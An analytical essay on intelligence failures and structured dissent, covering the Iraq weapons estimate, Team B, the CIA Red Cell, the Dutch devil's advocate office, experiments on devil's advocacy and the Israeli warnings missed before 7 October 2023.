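Analysts took missing evidence as a sign of concealment. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote that years of fruitless searches for the mobile facilities "indicate they are well hidden". When inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found nothing, analysts blamed the inspectors' inexperience.

Iraq had hidden weapons before, so analysts were right not to treat a failed search as decisive. But a failed search cannot make weapons more likely, because inspectors are at least as likely to find nothing when there are no weapons as when there are. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that Iraq has weapons and thinks each search has a 70% chance of missing them. One failed search should lower the estimate to about 74%, and three independent ones to about 58%. If Iraq could hide its weapons perfectly, the estimate would stay at 80%.

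Saddam's obstruction of the inspectors was better evidence, since a government with nothing to hide has little reason to get in their way. But the Iraq Survey Group found that although he wanted the sanctions lifted, he also wanted Iran to believe he still had weapons of mass destruction. His generals learned only in late 2002 that Iraq had none.

### Was the belief reasonable?

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University who studied the case, argued that the agencies' belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction was reasonable on the evidence but too certain. He thought better analysts would have reached much the same conclusion with more doubt. The two inquiries' findings partly support his view. The Senate committee thought analysts could reasonably suspect that Iraq had kept old weapons, but found that they had presented their judgments as facts. The WMD Commission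 doubted that analysts would have changed their conclusion even if they had considered whether Saddam had disarmed.

Jervis's argument works less well for the nuclear programme. The CIA and the DIA said that without the tubes they would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding it, and the commission found that an even-handed reading suggested the tubes were for rockets. More careful analysts could therefore have reached a different conclusion on the most important question from the evidence available at the time.

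Both inquiries reported finding no political pressure on the analysts. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the commission had left open whether the White House's pushing had caused the problem. Analysts did say that the approaching war affected them. They knew American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, so they leaned towards the worst case without telling their readers.

The agencies drafted and approved the estimate in under three weeks, without outside reviewers. A senior official thought reviewers would only have been "an amen chorus". No one used a red team or devil's advocate to question whether Iraq had the weapons at all.

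### Team B

An outside challenge can also make an alarming story worse. In the late 1950s American agencies overestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build, and in the 1960s they underestimated it. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter accused the CIA of chronic underestimation. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, then proposed an experiment in "competitive analysis". In 1976 government analysts, known as Team A, prepared the usual estimate of Soviet strategic forces while outsiders, known as Team B, wrote their own from the same secret evidence.

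Team B had three panels, which examined Soviet missile accuracy, air defences and objectives, according to Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*. The objectives panel caused most of the controversy. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and its members and advisers included Daniel Graham, a general who had run the DIA, and Paul Wolfowitz, a young arms control official. In its report, which the CIA later released as *Intelligence Community Experiment in Competitive Analysis* (1976), the panel acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately chosen people who took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

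The CIA had previously estimated that the Soviet Union wanted military parity with the United States, but the panel concluded that it wanted superiority. Pipes told The Harvard Crimson that the Soviets sought "global hegemony". The panel accused the CIA of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, who mostly believed that nobody could win a nuclear war. It also complained that analysts studied each Soviet weapon in isolation and so missed the larger pattern.

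Several of the panel's claims turned out to be wrong. It suggested that the Soviet Union might have built 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was less than half that. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy could detect submarines without listening for them, yet suggested that the navy might have secretly deployed a system that could. Analysts later made the same mistake about Iraq. A CIA review in 1989 found that even the agencies' own estimates from 1974 to 1986 had exaggerated how quickly Moscow would modernise its strategic forces, so on that question Team B had pushed in the wrong direction. Powerbase's *Team B* quotes Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, who thought it unsurprising that ominous assumptions had led to "more ominous findings".

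Pipes defended the exercise in a 1986 article, *Team B*. Its defenders argue that the team's job was to make the strongest opposing case from the same evidence, not a balanced one. They also say the team was right that Soviet officers did not share American ideas about nuclear war. War plans revealed after the Cold War give them some support, since they show that Warsaw Pact commanders planned to fight with nuclear weapons if war came. But these plans are weak evidence of a wish to start a war. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the analytical faults Team B identified still distort American assessments.

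The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* considered outside review legitimate and some of the criticisms valid, especially on technical questions. But it found that the exercise was less useful than it could have been because the panel on objectives represented only one segment of opinion. No team was made up of people who thought the CIA was too alarmed. Readers could compare the official estimate only with a more frightening one, which made the official estimate look moderate.

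The WMD Commission wanted formal contrarian groups but warned that they must not simply take a harder line, as Team B had. A Team B on Iraq whose members were chosen the same way would probably have asked whether the agencies were underestimating Saddam. Something similar happened in 2002, when Wolfowitz was deputy secretary of defense. Pentagon policy staff re-examined the CIA's reports on Iraq and al-Qaeda and argued that the links were stronger than the agency believed. Later inquiries found no working alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

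### What each kind of error costs

The invasion of Iraq and the years of violence that followed killed about 4,500 American service members and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians, far more people than Israel lost in the 1973 war.

The estimate's contribution to those deaths is disputed. Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, acknowledged that Congress might not have authorised force if it had known the truth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. Jervis thought the administration had already made up its mind, as quoted in E-International Relations' *Why Did ‘Intelligence’ Fail Britain and America in Iraq?* The timing supports his view, since senators had asked for the estimate and the administration was making its public case for war before the agencies wrote it. The estimate probably did more to win votes in Congress than to persuade the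 president.

The harm Team B did is harder to trace. Some of its members later worked for Ronald Reagan, who greatly increased military spending. But spending had begun to rise under Jimmy Carter, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 would have pushed it up anyway.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how leaders respond. Israel could have sent its reserves home after a mistaken call-up, but the United States could not undo an invasion. The United States also had more time than Israel, which had days at most. The 2002 estimate was that Iraq would not have a nuclear weapon before 2007, and inspectors were already back in the country. A few more months of inspections would have done little harm compared with a war and could have exposed the errors.

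### Does every cure for misses cause false alarms?

An organisation that has just missed a danger will want to warn sooner next time. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that this causes new failures, because analysts who assume the worst raise more false alarms, which cost money and may provoke the other side. He concluded that reorganising intelligence services cannot prevent failure, since reforms weaken with time and many sources of error are dilemmas with no solution.

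Iraq fits this argument well. Analysts had underestimated its weapons before 1991 and were determined not to do so again. The Senate committee thought that criticism of the agencies for failing to "connect the dots" before the 11 September 2001 attacks probably reinforced this bias. Estimates of Soviet missiles had swung similarly, and Team B was partly a reaction to the low estimates of the 1960s.

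Betts also blamed the worst failures mainly on leaders rather than analysts. The Iraq case supports him only in part, because the analysts themselves were wrong. But leaders do make it harder to express doubt. In The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, Jervis observes that presidents want clear answers, both to sell their policies and to sleep at night. In the 2002 estimate, the agencies admitted that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the Gulf War, but this appeared on page 13, after two statements that Iraq was rebuilding it.

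Analysts must trade misses against false alarms if their evidence stays the same and they change only how much of it they need before they warn. But many of the errors over Iraq could have been avoided without making analysts any more likely to miss a real weapon. The CIA could have looked up the dimensions of an Italian rocket. It could have examined the documents behind the Niger story when an Italian journalist gave them to the American embassy in Rome in October 2002. When international inspectors later saw the documents, they immediately recognized them as forgeries. One gave the day as Wednesday for a date in July 2000 that was a Friday. The DIA could have withdrawn the report of a source it knew to be a fabricator.

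## Do devil's advocates and red teams improve judgment?

A government that has just missed a danger often appoints someone to disagree with its analysts. American analysts, like the Israelis, failed to foresee the war of October 1973, and within weeks the CIA's director, William Colby, wanted their work to include "an automatic challenge" to agreed judgments. The WMD Commission asked for something similar after the intelligence failure on Iraq's weapons. Experiments suggest that an appointed critic is usually better than no critic, and that a colleague who really disagrees is better still. The effect of appointed critics inside governments is much harder to judge, because few agencies have kept records showing whether a challenge changed a decision.

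### Who does the disagreeing

A devil's advocate is a person or office assigned to argue against the prevailing judgment, whether or not they believe the counter-argument. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 assigned an official to argue against each candidate for sainthood. The role is meant to correct agreement that comes too easily, because analysts who all accept a premise rarely look for its weak points.

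A red team plays the adversary, or attacks a plan or system to find what its owners missed. Red teams are meant to correct people's habit of assuming that an enemy sees a problem the way they do. In 1973, Israeli analysts thought Sadat would wait for bombers before attacking. A red team told to seize a strip of Sinai without bombers might have thought of using anti-aircraft missiles instead.

Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teams, also counts as red teamers the people companies pay to break into their buildings and computer networks (*Red Team*, a transcript of a Council on Foreign Relations talk). Anyone can check whether they got in, but there is no such test for a red team's argument about what a foreign leader intends.

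Sincere dissenters actually hold the minority view, as Lieutenant Siman-Tov did in 1973 and the Energy Department's experts did on the aluminium tubes. Nobody appoints them, and their superiors may not want to hear from them. The Church has also tried sincere dissent. It abolished the traditional office of devil's advocate in 1983, but it later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against making her a saint. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells the story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). The Church listened to Hitchens and decided that his argument was irrelevant.

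### A failure of imagination

The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that the most important failure was one of imagination. It found that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had never analyzed, from the enemy's perspective, how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon, or developed indicators for such an attack. A CIA officer quoted in WORLD's *Red Cell insider* thought an analyst who predicted the 9/11 attacks a day earlier would probably have been "laughed out of the room". The commission wanted the government to make the exercise of imagination routine, even bureaucratic.

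Before the September 11 attacks, officials not only lacked imagination but also failed to fix weaknesses they knew about. From 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration had a red team of six or seven security experts who, according to Zenko, consistently smuggled weapons and explosives past airport screeners. The team reported its findings, but the agency did little to make the airlines improve. Better screening might not have stopped the hijackers, since the rules of the time allowed passengers to carry short knives.

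Two days after the September 11 attacks, the CIA's director, George Tenet, ordered the creation of a unit called the Red Cell. It began with six or seven members, whom Tenet chose because they were not experts on terrorism. He told them he wanted to "piss off" senior officials. The unit marked its reports so that no reader would mistake them for the agency's considered view. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) quotes the unit's instructions to provoke thought rather than give an authoritative assessment.

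The Red Cell had existed for about a year when the agencies wrote their estimate on Iraq. One of its declassified reports, dated a week before the invasion, is numbered 107, which works out to about six reports a month if the numbers run in sequence. That report and another from the same week discuss what might happen if Saddam went into exile. The unit had permission to be imaginative, but it was writing about Saddam's next move while the premise that he had the weapons went untested.

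Marchio, a former evaluator of intelligence reports, calls the Red Cell a success but does not name a decision that it changed. Zenko thought it had "tremendous appeal and traction". Richard Haass, who chaired Zenko's talk and had worked at the State Department after the attacks, was less sure. He suggested that once a unit calls itself a red team, officials can easily dismiss its members as gadflies. Zenko conceded that readers become inured to the reports, and said the CIA tried to time them to fit the president's schedule. The agency could have measured the unit's influence by asking officials for their own estimates before and after they read a report. Without something like that, nobody can tell whether a report changed readers' minds or only entertained them.

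### Was bin Laden in the compound?

In 2010 the CIA traced a courier for al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It had no photograph or intercepted call that placed bin Laden there. Before President Barack Obama decided what to do, several groups separately estimated the odds that bin Laden was in the compound. The Council on Foreign Relations lists this case among the examples in Zenko's book.

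Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, estimates of the chance that he was there varied widely, according to accounts by the journalists Mark Bowden and Peter Bergen. The CIA officer leading the hunt was about 95% sure. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%, and he told the president that the circumstantial case for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq had been stronger than this one. Late in the planning, Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, had a red team of analysts from outside the hunt re-examine the evidence. Its most sceptical member put the chance at 40%.

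Obama decided that the odds were about even and ordered the raid in which Navy commandos killed bin Laden on 2 May 2011. He later complained that the percentages had disguised the uncertainty. Everyone was looking at much the same evidence, so the spread in their estimates mostly reflected differences in judgment. But calling the odds "about even" discarded some information, since a simple average of 40%, 60%, 80% (a figure several officials gave) and 95% is about 69%.

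The red team probably did not change the main decision. Leiter reportedly told Obama that even 40% was far better than anything the government had had in ten years, so the raid made sense even on the lowest estimate. Doubt may have affected the choice of a raid over bombing, which would have put no Americans at risk on the ground but might have left no proof of who had been inside. Morell's doubts had already given the president that reason to prefer a raid, and no one can say how much the red team added.

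The result is also only mild evidence that the CIA's team leader was the better judge, since bin Laden's presence was 2.4 times as likely on an estimate of 95% as on one of 40%. The red team moved the president's advisers away from the truth here, but that doesn't make it a mistake to have consulted it, because the same procedure would have moved them towards the truth on Iraq.

### The Dutch office

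The Dutch military intelligence service has had a devil's advocate since 2008, so it offers a rare chance to see how the role changes over time. Claver, who holds the post, describes it in *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch military intelligence*. He reports directly to the service's director and has a small team with full access to the service's information. In the early years, the team reviewed dozens of finished reports a year and discussed its criticisms with the analysts who had written them.

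The office then took on other work, including examining how much the service relied on information from foreign allies and, from 2012, when budgets were tight, designing a system for matching money to intelligence needs. Some departments began to see it as management checking up on them instead of as a colleague reviewing their work. Claver and van de Meeberg (2021), in *Devil's Advocacy within Dutch military intelligence (2008-2020)*, write that the office gives managers valuable feedback on the whole service.

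Claver's account gives good reasons to think the reviews were useful, but it includes no example of an estimate that turned out better because of one. Since the office can't review every report, the service could test this by choosing at random which ones get reviewed, then later scoring the forecasts in the reviewed and unreviewed reports. If analysts were right 70% of the time without a review and 80% with one, the service would need about 290 forecasts in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 40 reviews a year with one forecast in each, that would take about seven years, though most reports contain more than one forecast.

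The Dutch devil's advocate also differs from the Church's. According to Claver, its aim is to test an assessment's logic rather than prove it wrong, so the office can conclude that a report is sound.

### Appointed and sincere dissent in the laboratory

According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. The comparison group usually heard an expert recommend a plan that nobody criticised. The experiments therefore show that having an appointed critic is better than having none, in tasks where the experimenter knows the right answer or can grade the decision.

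Nemeth asked whether an appointed critic is as good as a sincere one. In a study begun in 1998, she seated people in groups of four at a table with partitions between them, and they discussed a personal injury case by computer. Each had to choose a level of compensation, and all of them initially favoured a low award. The computer supplied every message that a participant saw from the others. In one version, everybody agreed. In the other two, one person argued for high compensation, using the same arguments both times. Participants believed that this person was giving a sincere opinion in one version and had been asked by the experimenter to argue that side in the other.

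Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most ideas of their own and considered both sides evenly. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position than those who had faced a sincere dissenter did. Nemeth concludes that the devil's advocate had helped them convince themselves they were right all along.

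*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports a second experiment, which compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates. Participants knew that one advocate privately agreed with the majority and that another believed the case she was making, but they did not know what the third thought. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and then each participant suggested as many solutions as possible. Participants who had faced the sincere dissenter suggested more and better solutions than those who had faced a devil's advocate. Results did not differ measurably among the three devil's advocates, so even an advocate who believed her case was less effective than the sincere dissenter when the group knew that the experimenter had asked her to argue it.

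These results do not show that devil's advocates are useless, although people often read them that way. Nemeth measured the number and balance of people's ideas, not whether they reached the right answer, and an analyst could list ten possibilities and still choose the wrong one. Every version of the second experiment included a dissenter, so it could not show whether an appointed one is better than none. Schwenk's finding and Nemeth's can therefore both be true.

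Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested genuine dissent and devil's advocacy in one experiment. They divided 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three. In some groups all three members already favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Half the groups of each type used a devil's advocate. The researchers then observed whether the groups sought information that might count against the option they preferred.

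In one experiment, real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their view. Confidence explained much of the effect, since groups that agreed from the start felt surer of themselves and checked less. This one-sided searching is the third route to capture, in which a threat narrative determines what analysts collect. The size of the difference is uncertain because each version of the experiment had about 17 groups, but a review of related studies by Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) also reports that appointed dissent reduces the bias and genuine dissent reduces it more.

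Real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency of groups of three to keep putting money into a losing choice. The tendency fell in groups that had both a real difference of opinion and a devil's advocate. One explanation is that a nervous minority feels freer to keep talking when someone else has the formal role of objecting. If so, an agency would do better to find and protect an analyst who already has doubts than to assign someone to object when everyone agrees.

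A dissenter can improve a group's judgment even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision. Each member held different facts, so no one could identify the best candidate without pooling them. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite almost never found the best candidate. Groups that began by disagreeing found the best candidate more often, even when every member's first choice was wrong, mainly because they discussed the facts more thoroughly. Israel's intelligence service also failed to pool its facts in 1973, when the officer watching the Syrians never heard of King Hussein's warning.

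### Why playing a role weakens the argument

A sincere objection can be evidence against a judgment even before anyone hears the reasons for it. Suppose analysts are 80% confident in a judgment, and a colleague who speaks only from conviction objects to 40% of wrong judgments and 10% of sound ones. If she objects, the analysts should lower their confidence to 50%. A devil's advocate objects to every judgment, sound or not, so the analysts should stay at 80% unless the content of the argument gives them reason to change.

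The same reasoning applies to a sincere colleague who objects to everything. It also suggests an advantage of the Dutch arrangement, since a refusal is informative when it comes from a reviewer who often approves reports.

This can't be the whole explanation. In Nemeth's second experiment, participants knew that one of the devil's advocates believed what she was arguing, so her objection should have counted for as much as the sincere dissenter's. Nemeth suggests that people have less reason to work out a reply to someone playing a part, because they can't persuade her to change her position, and that playing a part takes less courage than standing alone. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she adds that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that one real challenger frees other people to think for themselves.

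American officials had worked out some of this in 1974, when Colby's staff interviewed them about creating a devil's advocate for the intelligence agencies. One objection was that the role pushes whoever holds it towards more and more extreme positions, partly because everyone knows they are playing a part. George Carver, who oversaw the national estimates, warned that it was rash to assume that majorities were always wrong. The staff observed that managers tended to favour the versions least likely to have any real effect. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the plan.

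### Can a laboratory tell us about an intelligence service?

Many experiments on dissent have used students, who spend an hour or so on an unfamiliar problem they will never hear about again. Intelligence analysts know their subject, work with the same colleagues for years, and have careers that depend on the outcome. A sceptic could reasonably say that an experiment about compensation for an injury has little bearing on intelligence assessments of Egypt.

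The objection about students is easier to answer. Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues ran their 2002 experiment with employees and managers and found the same ordering as Nemeth. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) studied fast-rising middle managers working on strategic planning, and found that groups using structured conflict made better decisions than groups that sought consensus.

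The difference between the laboratory and a real warning office is more serious, and it could work in either direction. Experts who have publicly defended a judgment have more to lose by dropping it than volunteers who formed an opinion ten minutes ago, so an appointed critic may achieve even less with them. But a devil's advocate in an experiment recites a script, while a real one can spend weeks in the files and find new evidence, such as the dimensions of an Italian rocket. Laboratory studies that hold the arguments constant therefore exclude the main way a real devil's advocate could improve judgment.

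Sincere dissent may also cause more trouble in organizations than the experiments suggest. De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis of team studies found that teams that argued more about their tasks tended to perform worse. Struggling teams may have more to argue about, so this does not prove that arguing hurt their performance. Even so, experiments in which strangers disagree mildly for an hour are a poor guide to a feud between two departments.

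A little evidence comes from intelligence agencies themselves. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, examined a sample of American intelligence reports. The minority that used formal techniques, which include devil's advocacy, covered a broader range of possible outcomes. This is consistent with the techniques helping, but analysts who were already open-minded may have been more likely to use them.

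### What a challenger needs

Access to raw evidence matters most for a devil's advocate, whose objection can persuade only through its content. Someone who sees only the finished report can point out a gap in the reasoning, but will not discover that an agency never withdrew a fabricator's statements. The Dutch office has full access.

A challenger also needs to be independent of the people whose judgment is under review, which is hard to combine with knowing the evidence. Richard Shryock, who led the American review of the 1973 failure, wanted a challenger who did not share the analysts' preconceptions and had not read all the current reporting. Tenet applied the same idea to the Red Cell. But outsiders need insiders to guide them through the evidence, and those insiders can pass on their assumptions. A small team that combines a specialist from another field with one person who knows the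 files seems the best compromise, though I know of no experiment that has tested it.

The critic's sincere belief is the condition with the strongest experimental support, but managers can't order it. They can make room for it by asking analysts for private estimates before a meeting, so that doubters don't learn the majority's view first, and by giving the role of critic to someone who disagrees. They can also speak last. Frey and Schulz-Hardt found that groups with a directive leader were more one-sided in their search for supporting evidence.

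None of this helps if the audience can ignore the challenge, as the aviation officials did. Zenko's main advice is that a red team is pointless unless the boss wants it. Fewer bosses want one than you might think. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013) describes an experiment in which leaders often reacted badly to suggestions that their favoured plan had problems. One official asked in 1974 what he was supposed to do with a devil's advocate's paper, apart from asking policymakers to worry about it. A workable answer is to make the people who wrote the estimate reply in writing before the estimate goes out, saying which evidence they think the critic has wrong and what new fact would change their minds. The timing matters because Frey and Schulz-Hardt also found that pressure to justify a decision can make people search for information more selectively when the decision may prove objectively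 wrong.

A challenger can have all of these advantages and still be wrong, as Team B was after its organisers chose people who already leaned one way. An agency that picks its critics should therefore include some who think it is too alarmed and some who think it is too calm, and record which of them turn out to be right.

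## Why did Israel's devil's advocate office not prevent the surprise of October 2023?

On 7 October 2023, thousands of fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled the Gaza Strip, broke through the border fence into southern Israel, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israeli military intelligence had set up an office to argue against its own estimates after the surprise attack of 1973. The head of that office disputed the agency's estimate of Hamas four times in late September 2023, but there is no public sign that anyone acted differently as a result.

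### The safeguards built after 1973

Until 2006, Yosef Kuperwasser ran the research division of military intelligence, which writes Israel's national estimate. In *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007), he was confident that the safeguards introduced after the Agranat Commission worked. He concluded that they had all weakened in *The Perfect Storm* (2025), his Hebrew post-mortem of the Hamas attack.

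The best known is the review office, known in Israel as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic Talmudic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite makes more sense". Its officers criticise the analysts' papers and write opposing ones, which go straight to the director of military intelligence and all major decision makers. They also write about sudden changes for the worse that nobody in the defence establishment expects. In 2007 Kuperwasser described them as experienced, creative people whom the analysts respected.

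Analysts could also dissent by writing a "different opinion" memo, which the service created with Lieutenant Siman-Tov's ignored papers of 1973 in mind. Anyone who disagreed with the official estimate was supposed to use the memo to tell the whole service. Few people wrote one. In 2007 Kuperwasser guessed that this was because the official estimate already included analysts' various opinions. By 2025 he was saying that the service firmly suppressed people who spoke up.

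The army's regional commands also began to write their own estimates, and the Mossad, the Foreign Ministry and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, set up analysis departments. By 2023 at least five bodies had some duty to warn of an attack from Gaza. They worked from similar information by similar methods, and all five were wrong. Five offices that share sources and premises will miss a danger nearly as often as a single office would. If the five had been independent, each with a one-in-five chance of missing the danger, all of them would have missed it about once in 3,000 cases.

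The last safeguard was meant to stop analysts from explaining away warning signs. Military intelligence drew up a list of indicators that obliged it to issue a warning even if its analysts had another explanation for them, and the research division met every day to discuss warning. As far as Kuperwasser knows, the service had dropped both the list and the meetings long before 2023. Peace with Egypt and Jordan and the decline of Syria had made a conventional invasion seem unlikely. Herzi Halevi, the army's chief of staff when Hamas attacked, had said in 2015, as director of military intelligence, that the service's role in war had changed from classic warning to supporting the troops.

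### The concept of 2023

Most senior officers in 2023 believed that Israel had deterred Hamas, that its leaders were busy governing Gaza, and that it was too weak for a large attack. They thought Hamas did not want to repeat the war of May 2021, and noted that it had stayed out of two later rounds of fighting between Israel and Palestine Islamic Jihad, a smaller Gazan group. Israeli governments tried to prolong the calm by letting in money from Qatar and admitting thousands of Gazans to work in Israel. Uri Bar-Joseph, a historian of the 1973 war, recalls in *Between Two Failures* (2025) that the director of military intelligence, Aharon Haliva, publicly predicted in September 2022 that the quiet would last at least five more years.

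The evidence that Hamas was deterred was weaker than the evidence for the 1973 concept. In 1973, the belief that Sadat would not attack until he had bombers came from an agent close to him. In 2023, the political scientist Janice Stein points out in *Bringing Politics Back In*, Israeli leaders inferred what Hamas wanted from what it had not done. But Hamas would have stayed out of Islamic Jihad's fights whether it was deterred or saving its strength for a larger attack. Hamas leaders encouraged the belief that they were deterred, and they apparently staged conversations for Israeli eavesdroppers.

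Bar-Joseph identifies a further premise, that Israel's intelligence collectors would give timely warning even if the estimate of Hamas was wrong. Zeira had trusted his listening devices in the same way. In Gaza the collectors relied on a group of advanced technical sources that the Israeli press calls "the secret tool", and let other sources lapse. Military intelligence had stopped recruiting agents in Gaza more than a decade before the war. It broke up its open-source intelligence unit in 2021, and its signals intelligence arm, Unit 8200, stopped monitoring the walkie-talkies that Hamas fighters used in training.

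### The plan and the rehearsals

In April 2022 Unit 8200 obtained a Hamas attack plan, which Israelis called Jericho Wall. Under the plan, Hamas would open with rockets, use drones against the cameras and guns on the fence, and send gunmen by paraglider and motorcycle to seize army posts and villages. An earlier version had reached Israel in 2018. Officers briefed Haliva and the commanders responsible for Gaza, who judged the plan far beyond Hamas's ability. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports that Halevi first heard of the plan two weeks into the war. Southern Command, which guarded the Gaza border, assumed that at worst about 70 attackers would cross at two points, but around 5,000 crossed.

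A captured plan is modest evidence by itself, because armed groups write many plans they never use. Rehearsals are stronger evidence, and Israeli soldiers saw many. Lookouts, young women who watched the border on screens, reported daily drone flights near the fence and Hamas practising on a replica of an Israeli observation post. On 12 September 2023 Hamas rehearsed the whole operation in an exercise it had held in December in the three previous years. A week later, intelligence officers in the Gaza Division circulated a report on Hamas units practising raids and hostage-taking.

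A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, known publicly as V, compared the training with the captured document. She wrote to the division's intelligence chief and other officers that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". IDA, an American defence research institute, also quotes a lieutenant colonel who replied to her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me."

### Four warnings of a confrontation

The head of the review office was meanwhile arguing that the quiet would not last. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report on a letter he wrote in December 2023. By his account, he made this argument in notes he sent out on 21 and 26 September, at the intelligence branch's annual strategic assessment on 26 September, and in a weekly debate before the director the next day.

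He predicted that Hamas would soon "launch a confrontation with Israel". He reasoned that Hamas could see Israel and Saudi Arabia moving towards normal relations and its rival in the West Bank, the Palestinian Authority, recovering some strength. The published extracts don't give a date or form of attack, or mention Jericho Wall or the September exercise. On this evidence, he expected the calm to end but did not foresee a mass ground assault.

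The office had challenged the premise about Hamas's intentions but not the one about its capabilities, so a reader could have accepted his whole argument and still left the border thinly guarded. Israel's earlier confrontations with Hamas had mostly meant rockets and air strikes. Suppose the notes persuaded a general to raise his estimate of the chance of a confrontation that autumn from 5% to 50%, and he thought one confrontation in a hundred would begin with a mass ground assault. His estimate of the chance of such an assault would have risen from one in 2,000 to one in 200. He would probably have checked the missile defences first.

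The office head wrote that his notes went to all the decision makers in the army and the government, but it is unclear what those people did with them. Kuperwasser wrote in 2025 that he did not know whether the office had dissented at all, and that if it had, it influenced nobody. The office head's account should be treated with caution because he was describing his own foresight after a catastrophe. But he gave dates and said the notes went to many people, so anyone who had not received them could easily have contradicted him.

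About two weeks before the attack, Major General Yaron Finkelman, the head of Southern Command, asked military intelligence to re-examine its estimate of Hamas. Military intelligence gave the task to the head of the Palestinian desk in its own research division instead of the review office, whose purpose was to check such estimates. The desk head found no reason to change the estimate.

The warnings also came at a bad moment. Stein cites reporting that Southern Command had braced for a limited attack around Yom Kippur, on 24 and 25 September, bringing in extra infantry and alerting the air force. The army denies having received warnings at that time. When nothing happened, officers decided that Hamas had seen the preparations and backed down. The office head sent his second note the next day, to people who had just seen an expected attack fail to happen. The absence of war in May 1973 had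 similarly reassured Zeira's analysts.

### The last night

At about 11 p.m. on 6 October, a young intelligence officer received signs that a Hamas commander was preparing a raid. Senior officers spoke by phone at midnight and decided that it was an exercise. Then hundreds of phones in Gaza began to use Israeli SIM cards. The Shin Bet had planted such cards to give warning of an attack, and a former director of military intelligence, Tamir Heyman, later called them a red button that "screams war" when it flashes.

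Michigan Public (2025) reports that the Shin Bet's own inquiry found agents dismissed the SIM card activations because Hamas had activated a similar number a year before. One earlier false alarm was a poor reason to ignore them. Suppose Hamas always activated the cards the night before an attack, and did so about once a year without attacking. Activations would then be about 365 times as likely on the eve of an attack as on any other night. An officer who had put the chance of an attack the next day at one in 5,000 should have raised it to about 7%, which was more than enough to justify waking the garrison.

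The earlier activation of the phones may not have been a false alarm. According to Zitun, Hamas first meant to invade during the Jewish holidays in the autumn of 2022 and postponed the attack to train its best units further. The activation may be unrelated to that plan, but if Hamas turned on the phones in 2022 while it was preparing to invade, Israeli officers treated those real preparations as a reason to ignore the ones in 2023.

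In July 2022, Finkelman concluded that Hamas could surprise Israel only if it disguised its attack as a drill or if Israel mistook Hamas's heightened readiness for fear of an Israeli strike. Zitun reports that in a call at 3 a.m. on 7 October, Finkelman gave those same two explanations for what Hamas was doing.

A technical system in Unit 8200 had also been down since 11 p.m. The unit's commander says he reported the fault, but word never reached the army's chiefs, so they did not know that one of their sources was producing nothing because it was broken. They sent small teams south in case of a kidnapping. Nobody told the prime minister, and Hamas attacked at about 6:30 a.m.

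### What the inquiries found

The army published its main findings in February 2025. Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) notes that it kept part of the investigation secret. According to Zitun, the investigators listed at least ten warning signs in the two years before the war and assigned no personal blame. They wrote that the concept was deeply entrenched, that "there was no systematic effort to challenge it", and that nobody had detected any sign of the event in advance, "not even at the lowest intelligence level".

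The second statement is hard to reconcile with V's email. She gave no date, but she described the plan, said that Hamas was practising it and expected a hard battle. The second statement fits the review office better, since the office had warned of something else. The first statement is a harsh judgment on the office, because the army ran it solely to challenge the army's own estimates.

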